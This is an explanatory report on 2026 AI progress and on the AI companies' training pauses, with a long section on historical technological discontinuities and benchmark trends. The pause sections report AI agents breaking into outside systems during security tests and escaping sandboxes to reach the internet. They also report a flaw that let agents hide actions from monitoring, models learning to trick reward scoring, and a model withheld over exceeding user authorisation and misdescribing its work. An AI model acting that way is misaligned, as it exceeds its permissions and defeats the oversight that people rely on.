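Anthropic is, by its own account, further along than most companies in putting AI to use. In June 2026 it reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

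With Claude writing 80% of Anthropic's code, total output could have grown fivefold or not at all, depending on whether engineers still write as much as they used to or have handed four-fifths of their old work to Claude. The company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written by the end, and its developers made roughly 1.5 to two times as many pull requests as before.

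The 26% figure needs more caution, because Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude was leading. Anthropic also sells Claude and benefits if customers believe it can do advanced research. The rise over six months is large enough that it probably reflects some real change. The figure measures who does the work, not how much anyone discovers or whether the work speeds up later research.

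The rest of the economy is moving much more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes to the same question recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to say yes. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee uses AI or everyone does, so it can miss large increases in use at firms that already use AI.

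Almost any of these firms could open an account with an AI company today, but having to decide what to use AI for and change how their staff work delays them. Anthropic has had much less of this to do, since its staff build the tools, get new models before anyone else and mostly write software, the work that AI does best.

### Decisions to hold back

AI companies also decided several times in 2026 not to use something they had. Nearly all the dates below come from the companies themselves.

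| What the company held back | When it decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | April | Resumed after about a month |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | After a break-in by its agents in July | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | After the same break-in | Restarted on 28 August |
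| Anthropic: its riskier reinforcement learning | After its own July disclosures | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Released in stages from 3 September |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | About 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Announced on 30 November | Planned for January 2027 |

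OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

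The pause ended at different times for different work. Reinforcement learning on the latest models stopped for two weeks. OpenAI delayed the largest run until 28 August and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI used this time to build stronger barriers around its test environments, cut them off from the internet and extend its monitoring. Restarting the computers took very little of it. These weeks are evidence of how long a company takes to make training safer after an accident. A company that skipped the safety work could probably restart much sooner.

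OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began the release.

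The full delay was longer than those 27 days. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the training pause had already held Astra back by some weeks before OpenAI took extra time for safety checks. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't work out the total delay.

Astra's skills also became available at different times. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying users would get it over the following days. OpenAI planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity skills to a small group of testers first and widen access later. Those skills therefore stayed latent for most users, and OpenAI could make them available by changing who had permission to use them.

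### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's first long pause of the year came before any of these incidents. Reinforcement learning trains a model in environments, which contain tasks and a way to score the results. By spring 2026 Anthropic was making new environments faster than its staff could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to environments for about a month and rebuilt the system, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

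Anthropic had made a smaller correction in February that lost much less work. It noticed that a model in training was learning to trick its scoring, so it resumed training from a copy saved three days earlier. Developers can undo training quickly if they catch a problem early and have a saved copy.

Reassigning staff took longer than stopping machines. From early April, Anthropic reassigned around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

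On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside parties and, more briefly, its own tests. It also stopped riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a human check or better monitoring software.

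### From September to December 2026

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, with internet access cut off.

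The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, training had been running for 22 days, so anyone who expected to have time to act before it resumed was too late. Anyone relying on the announcement would have thought the pause lasted about 33 days, three times its real length.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. It found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

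OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never released it, because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within the limits of what users had authorised, or with how it described its work to them. Nearly two months later, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Those two months are not GPT-6.1's activation time, because OpenAI never put that model to public use. When a developer never releases a finished model, users see one larger step to the next version instead of two smaller ones.

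On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay, which moves the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January 2027. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from model development to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

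It is too early to say how much later the new model will arrive. Six weeks is a minimum, and the reassigned staff can't work on the model in the meantime. But the remaining developers could use the extra time to prepare a better training run, which would make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic has also added a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The company could copy the finished model to its research chips within minutes, so the wait will account for nearly all of the time between finishing the model and using it for this purpose.

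## Historical data on technological jumps

A company can copy a finished AI model across its chips within minutes, but this makes a jump only if the model is far better than the one it replaces. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, has looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, cotton gins and superconductors. Grace's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), gives the number of trends as 37 near its start and 38 near its end.

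The researchers collected about ninety suggested trends by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for graphs with abrupt rises and, according to Discover, offering $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then studied the ones for which they could find data. The resulting sample is not random, and about fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a jump. For each new record, a researcher decides whether earlier records followed a straight line or grew exponentially, and over what period. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last records of that period. The size of the jump is the number of years the new progress would have taken at the past rate, minus the number of years it actually took.

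Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longest bridge in the world has been getting 5 metres longer each year. The last record, set ten years ago, was 500 metres, and a new bridge spans 900:

$$\frac{900 - 500}{5} - 10 = 70 \text{ years.}$$

If the researcher decides instead that the record has been growing by 1% a year, the same bridge represents 59 years of progress and the jump shrinks to 49 years.

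AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges, without a statistical test, that it clearly departs from an established trend. The label is there because a new record often lands far from the best-guess line when the earlier data are sparse or noisy.

Jumps look enormous when they are measured in years of earlier progress and that progress was very slow. The tallest structures took 7,000 years to go from five metres to 13, and then Egypt built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. On an exponential trend, that fivefold rise equals about 11,000 years of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives more than 2,000-fold, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

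The method also doesn't count catching up as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the missing progress at once, the measured jump is zero.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
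| SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
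| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Aircraft had been improving for 16 years before Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the passenger liners. But no aircraft had the range to fly the roughly 1,600 miles, and by the time one did, it was about four times as fast as the liners. Because of this threshold effect, years of gradual gains in aircraft speed appeared in the transatlantic speed record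 all at once.

The first intercontinental missile caused a jump in transatlantic speed for a similar reason. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to do so was bound to break the transatlantic speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

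Nuclear weapons draw on a different source of energy than chemical explosives do. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that materials typically store about 100,000 times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by weight. Even the poorest nuclear store holds a thousand times more energy than the richest chemical one, with nothing in between, so engineers had no series of slightly better explosives to work through. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold, since it needs a minimum mass of material, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to the energy gap.

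The Paris Gun looks most like the release of a latent capability. Germany used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles, a jump in the altitude record. The gun was inaccurate, fired a small payload and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built one some time earlier but nobody had thought it worth the trouble, which would mean the record jumped because someone decided to build the gun.

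The second transatlantic telegraph cable also waited for a decision. The first had worked for about a month in 1858, which showed that such a cable was possible, but replacing it took eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence. Operators were sending messages less than a day after the ship carrying the new cable reached port.

### Fifty-three smaller events, or 48

AI Impacts' main page counts 53 events, in addition to the ten in the table, that produced smaller or less robust jumps. The 53 combine two groups that Grace's summary lists separately, five events with robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and 48 whose earlier trends were too unclear to judge. All 63 events together produced 88 jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

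### Where the jumps occurred

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

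Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The method may explain part of it. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster period, so the first points of that period will often count as jumps anyway.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Only three trends measured overall value, taking costs into account, and none of them jumped. Those three were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed something.

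All ten trends that sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential had jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This is a reason to trust extrapolation more when the past trend is regular, although false jumps are also easier to find in an irregular trend.

### Why the count is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. People suggested these trends because they looked abrupt, so the 32% should not be used as the chance of such a jump in AI. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but those jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

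In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history. He judged that 12 (24%) had a big jump. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure would fall to four in 50, or 8%. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspects that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

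One reader thought 8% might still be too high, since a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies and will probably include a jump. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. He raised his estimate of the probability of a large, robust jump in AI to perhaps 30%, but admitted that he had no principled way to derive that number.

The count also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per unit of weight equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Building one more bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). This comparison overstates the relative cost of nuclear weapons, because the first price covers a whole bomb and the second only the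 explosive. Even so, it rules out a saving anywhere near 2,000-fold.

The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. A ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year jump exists only for short messages. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends mostly on the choice of curve. Warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that accelerating curve shrinks the ship's jump from 400 years to 11 or 13.

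### Chess, and smooth curves that still shock people

In AI, the rating of the best chess program jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). The ratings come from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. A later calculation, in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years of progress.

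Both figures are well below the ten-year minimum, and part of the jump came from a change in test conditions, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses. The testers moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The match got enormous press coverage, but the Swedish ratings show nothing unusual for that year. People who followed the ratings knew that ordinary chess programs had been improving steadily for more than a decade.

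A reader of Sempere's post argues that findings like this make "continuous" almost useless as a description of risk, because with enough hindsight and archival work a researcher can find a smooth curve behind nearly anything, including the Industrial Revolution and the spread of the coronavirus. The reader asks whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs, and would rather know whether large groups of people had time to notice a change and adjust their decisions.

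Sempere answers that he did not rule out jumps just because they happened in several steps. He counts the improvement of radar during the Second World War as a jump because engineers made progress so fast, and it made German submarines much less effective.

The objection is a strong reason not to use these data to predict how society will experience AI. AI Impacts measured jumps in capability, but effects and outsiders' knowledge can jump even when capability doesn't. The data are still useful for judging how much warning is possible. A smooth curve gives people time to respond if they watch it and understand what it means, which the Aztecs had no chance to do.

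### Eleven arguments about human-level AI

AI Impacts also collected arguments that AI in particular will jump when it gets near human level. The last column shows whether the history of other technologies helps assess each argument.

| Argument | Reasoning | Do the historical data bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | Humans achieve far more than other apes after a short period of evolution | No |
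| Brain scaling | Somewhat larger brains seem to bring much greater abilities, so more hardware might too | No |
| Intelligence explosion | AI that improves AI makes each step faster than the last | Barely, since ships and bridges do not design their successors |
| One algorithm | Intelligence may depend on one simple idea | Partly, if simple ideas tend to cause jumps |
| Deployment scaling | Once one system exists, copies are cheap | Yes |
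| Training and running | Developing a system takes so much hardware that its owner can then run a vast number of copies | Yes |
| Starting high | The first working version may already be powerful | Yes |
| AlphaZero | This system for playing several games may itself have been a jump | Only if someone measures it against an earlier trend |
| Uneven skills | A system good enough to replace a person will be far better than people at some parts of the job | Yes |
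| Payoff thresholds | A small technical gain can unlock a large benefit | Yes |
| Competition with humans | Going from slightly worse than people to slightly better may change a system's value enormously | Partly, as a special case of a payoff threshold |

AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, though it regards the question as open. When it wrote this assessment, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and several of its replies rely on jumps being very rare. Those replies are weaker now, because the completed investigation found many more jumps and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

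The historical data strengthen the argument from uneven skills the most. Four of the ten jumps in the table occurred when a cable, an aircraft or a missile took over a task from an older kind of transport, and each time the new technology was already much faster when it could first do the job. This weakens AI Impacts' earlier objection that one kind of machine often replaces another, so large jumps would be common if replacement caused them.

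The evidence for payoff thresholds is mixed. The transatlantic flight shows that such thresholds exist. But AI Impacts objects that people who expect a large benefit will spend heavily to get it, so the cost uses up much of the gain. If a gun became a hundred times more useful at a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would pay nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The cost of early nuclear weapons fits this reasoning, but it is a single case with poor data.

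History is evidence against the two arguments about copying. Most products, especially software, are cheap to copy once someone has developed the first. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Copying makes an existing jump larger without causing one. A developer that could run half a million copies of a new model could probably have run about as many copies of the previous model the week before.

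### Overhangs after a halt

If governments stopped AI development for five years while chips kept improving, developers might make up the lost progress very quickly afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for a technology that grew steadily, halted because of an outside cause, and then rapidly returned to its old trend, but found no good example.

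The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving, and military aircraft got jets. Once private buyers could obtain jet engines, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people put serious money into the record, and someone would probably have built a jet car sooner if it had mattered more.

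Optical cables match the expected graph better, but nobody had halted their development. One generation needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a large gain. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry generally became more efficient. People drank less after the ban than before it, which suggests that alcohol had not suddenly become cheaper, but the study found no good data on production costs.

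Readers proposed another case in the LessWrong comments on *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warship building until 1936 while aircraft improved rapidly, and by one reader's weighting the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during World War II. The study's author found signs of catching up in the American and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. The tonnage data were wrong by a factor of ten in places. A navy's size also depends mostly on whether a country expects to fight, and the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan.

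One of the same readers argues that halts imposed from outside are very rare. If so, the several hundred graphs contain only a handful of real tests, and the lack of examples is weaker evidence against overhangs than the study's size suggests.

AI Impacts gives some reasons why catching up might be uncommon. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. Investors and skilled staff also leave a field that has stopped. And AI companies buy so many of the world's advanced chips that halting their work could also slow improvements in chips. These reasons apply much less to the AI companies' own pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks and left their investors and chip suppliers in place.

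An overhang can also build up without a halt. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC processor. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him three years later. Programmers developed the missing software gradually, and the Swedish computer chess ratings rose for decades without a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress.

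## Measurements of AI progress

Chess programs have had a single rating scale for decades, so anyone can check whether their strength ever jumped, but general-purpose AI models have no such scale. Researchers instead track these models' progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks and can make steady improvement look sudden.

### A task with 50 steps

Suppose a model has to complete 50 steps in a row, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes on different steps are independent. Then

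$$\text{chance of success} = (\text{reliability per step})^{50}$$

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

The error rate falls tenfold from each row to the next. The first tenfold cut adds 60 percentage points to the score, and the second adds 35. All the earlier progress, from 0% to 90% success per step, added half a point. If developers cut the error rate tenfold every two years (a hypothetical pace), the score would stay near zero for years and then rise by 60 points in two years, without any breakthrough.

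In real tasks, a model that checks its own work can recover from a mistake, but one early mistake can also make several later steps impossible.

The error rate per step is a better measure of how fast the model's skill is growing than the steep rise in completed jobs. The steep rise still matters to an employer who needs the finished job, because for them the threshold effect is real.

### Emergent abilities

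In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called abilities found only in the larger models emergent, because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small ones.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it works like a short version of the 50-step task. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that gave no partial credit.

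Discontinuous metrics explain many of the sharp curves, but not all of them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes studies in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous metrics.

Some of those studies replace model size with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on several tests stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. That value was about the same for models of different sizes. The same pattern appears when the metric is changed, so Schaeffer's reply doesn't explain it. Because loss falls smoothly, a developer can track it to anticipate the rise more easily, but the threshold is unknown until at least one model has been seen to cross it.

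Fine-tuning can give earlier warning of a sudden jump in ability. Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models that still performed at chance on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. They used the size of this shift to predict when models without the fine-tuning would gain the ability. In the best case, they could do this using models trained with a quarter of the compute those models would need. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, that is about a year's notice. Like the password experiments, the result suggests that a model that seems to lack a skill may need only a little training to show it.

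Other jumps come from random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times with different seeds and found that on some tasks the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The probability of learning the skill rose gradually with model size. A company that trains one model of each size would see a real, abrupt jump between two of them, even though the average over many training runs rises smoothly.

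Jumps also occur within a single training run. Kendiukhov describes an analysis by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier parts of a text after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The jump was in a continuous measure. Companies now train on trillions of tokens, so a model passes this point very early, long before anyone outside the company can use it.

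These results show that individual skills can appear abruptly. They are much weaker evidence that many skills will appear at once, because different skills have different thresholds.

### Two tests that filled up quickly

ARC Prize launched its puzzle-game test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness.

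FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5% (two or three problems). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct answers may therefore have been marked wrong in the earlier version. That can't account for much of a 90-point rise, but it makes the exact size of the rise meaningless.

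Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that shows how quickly a test can fill up when progress is steady:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is the slope, which describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. For example, a test might have a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.3 (both invented), while capability rises by 15 points a year.

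| Months since the start | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 5% |
| 4 | 155 | 18% |
| 8 | 160 | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 82% |
| 16 | 170 | 95% |

FrontierMath's history looks much like this table. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain with steady progress. If capability kept rising at 15 points a year, ARC-AGI-3's slope would have to be more than twice as steep as FrontierMath's. It may well be, since a player who misunderstands one rule of a game can fail every later level. If it isn't, models did jump at this kind of puzzle. Two or three scores from one test are too few to tell which explanation is right.

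### Epoch's combined index

A single benchmark is informative only while models score between 0 and 100%, so Ho and colleagues combined many. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, that together best reproduced the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. Epoch uses the same method, on a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

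| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

While FrontierMath went from nearly empty to nearly full, the index rose by about 16 points a year.

Epoch estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. A later Epoch analysis starts the faster period in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, and puts the rate at 14 points a year. The speedup can't be dated more precisely because only a few models set a new record each year.

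The speed-up made the trend steeper but produced no visible jump. A forecast that extrapolated the old rate of 8 points a year would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, or roughly two years behind at that rate. Forecasters can therefore be wrong by a large amount even when no single model is surprising.

The newest record is higher than the recent trend as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. Starting from GPT-5's 150 and adding 15 points a year gives about 169 for that date, so

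$$\text{jump} = \frac{174 - 169}{15} \approx 0.3 \text{ years,}$$

or about four months of progress. Part of that could come from Epoch's recent change to how it calculates scores, which moved those of most strong models by about a point. Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point.

METR had access to more data when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the index, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

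The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then continued at the same rate as before. The unreleased models fill in the gaps and make a faster rate more plausible. Outsiders may therefore mistake an acceleration for a jump because a company releases only some of its models.

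Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

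A combined index can hide a jump in one skill. If a model improves suddenly at puzzle games while its other skills stay on trend, the index barely moves. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better at coding than their overall capability would predict, and that Gemini models do better on a test that uses images.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes people an hour.

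The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR hires professionals to attempt each one and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

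GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days for the first figure and 107 to 161 for the second. The intervals don't overlap, which suggests a real speed-up, although the longer period includes the shorter one.

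The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new models. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

The required reliability matters even more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's figures for recent models:

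| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

In two months the best 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about 6%. Whether this looks like a jump therefore depends on which horizon is used.

The 12-hour estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of more than 11. At one doubling every 131 days, that factor equals 15 months of progress, so a jump equal to a whole year of progress could fall within the uncertainty about one model.

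### Where the time horizon runs out

The intervals get wider because the suite is running out of hard tasks. The longest take people about 30 hours. When a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its score depends on a handful of long ones, so one lucky success can change it a lot. In May 2026, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos, the point where the original chart ended. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

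METR may take some time to measure a new model or skip it entirely, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR skips a model, the next one it measures looks like a larger step on the chart.

Statisticians have also questioned whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises with human time across most of the range but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A slight improvement in a model can produce a large increase in its measured horizon in this range.

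Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plotted an estimate of each model's ability that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, the result almost matched METR's original chart. But they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which METR's usual method wouldn't detect.

The trend also changes little when one allows for errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, did this in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. Such an error would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and wouldn't affect the doubling time, unless METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks,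 which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

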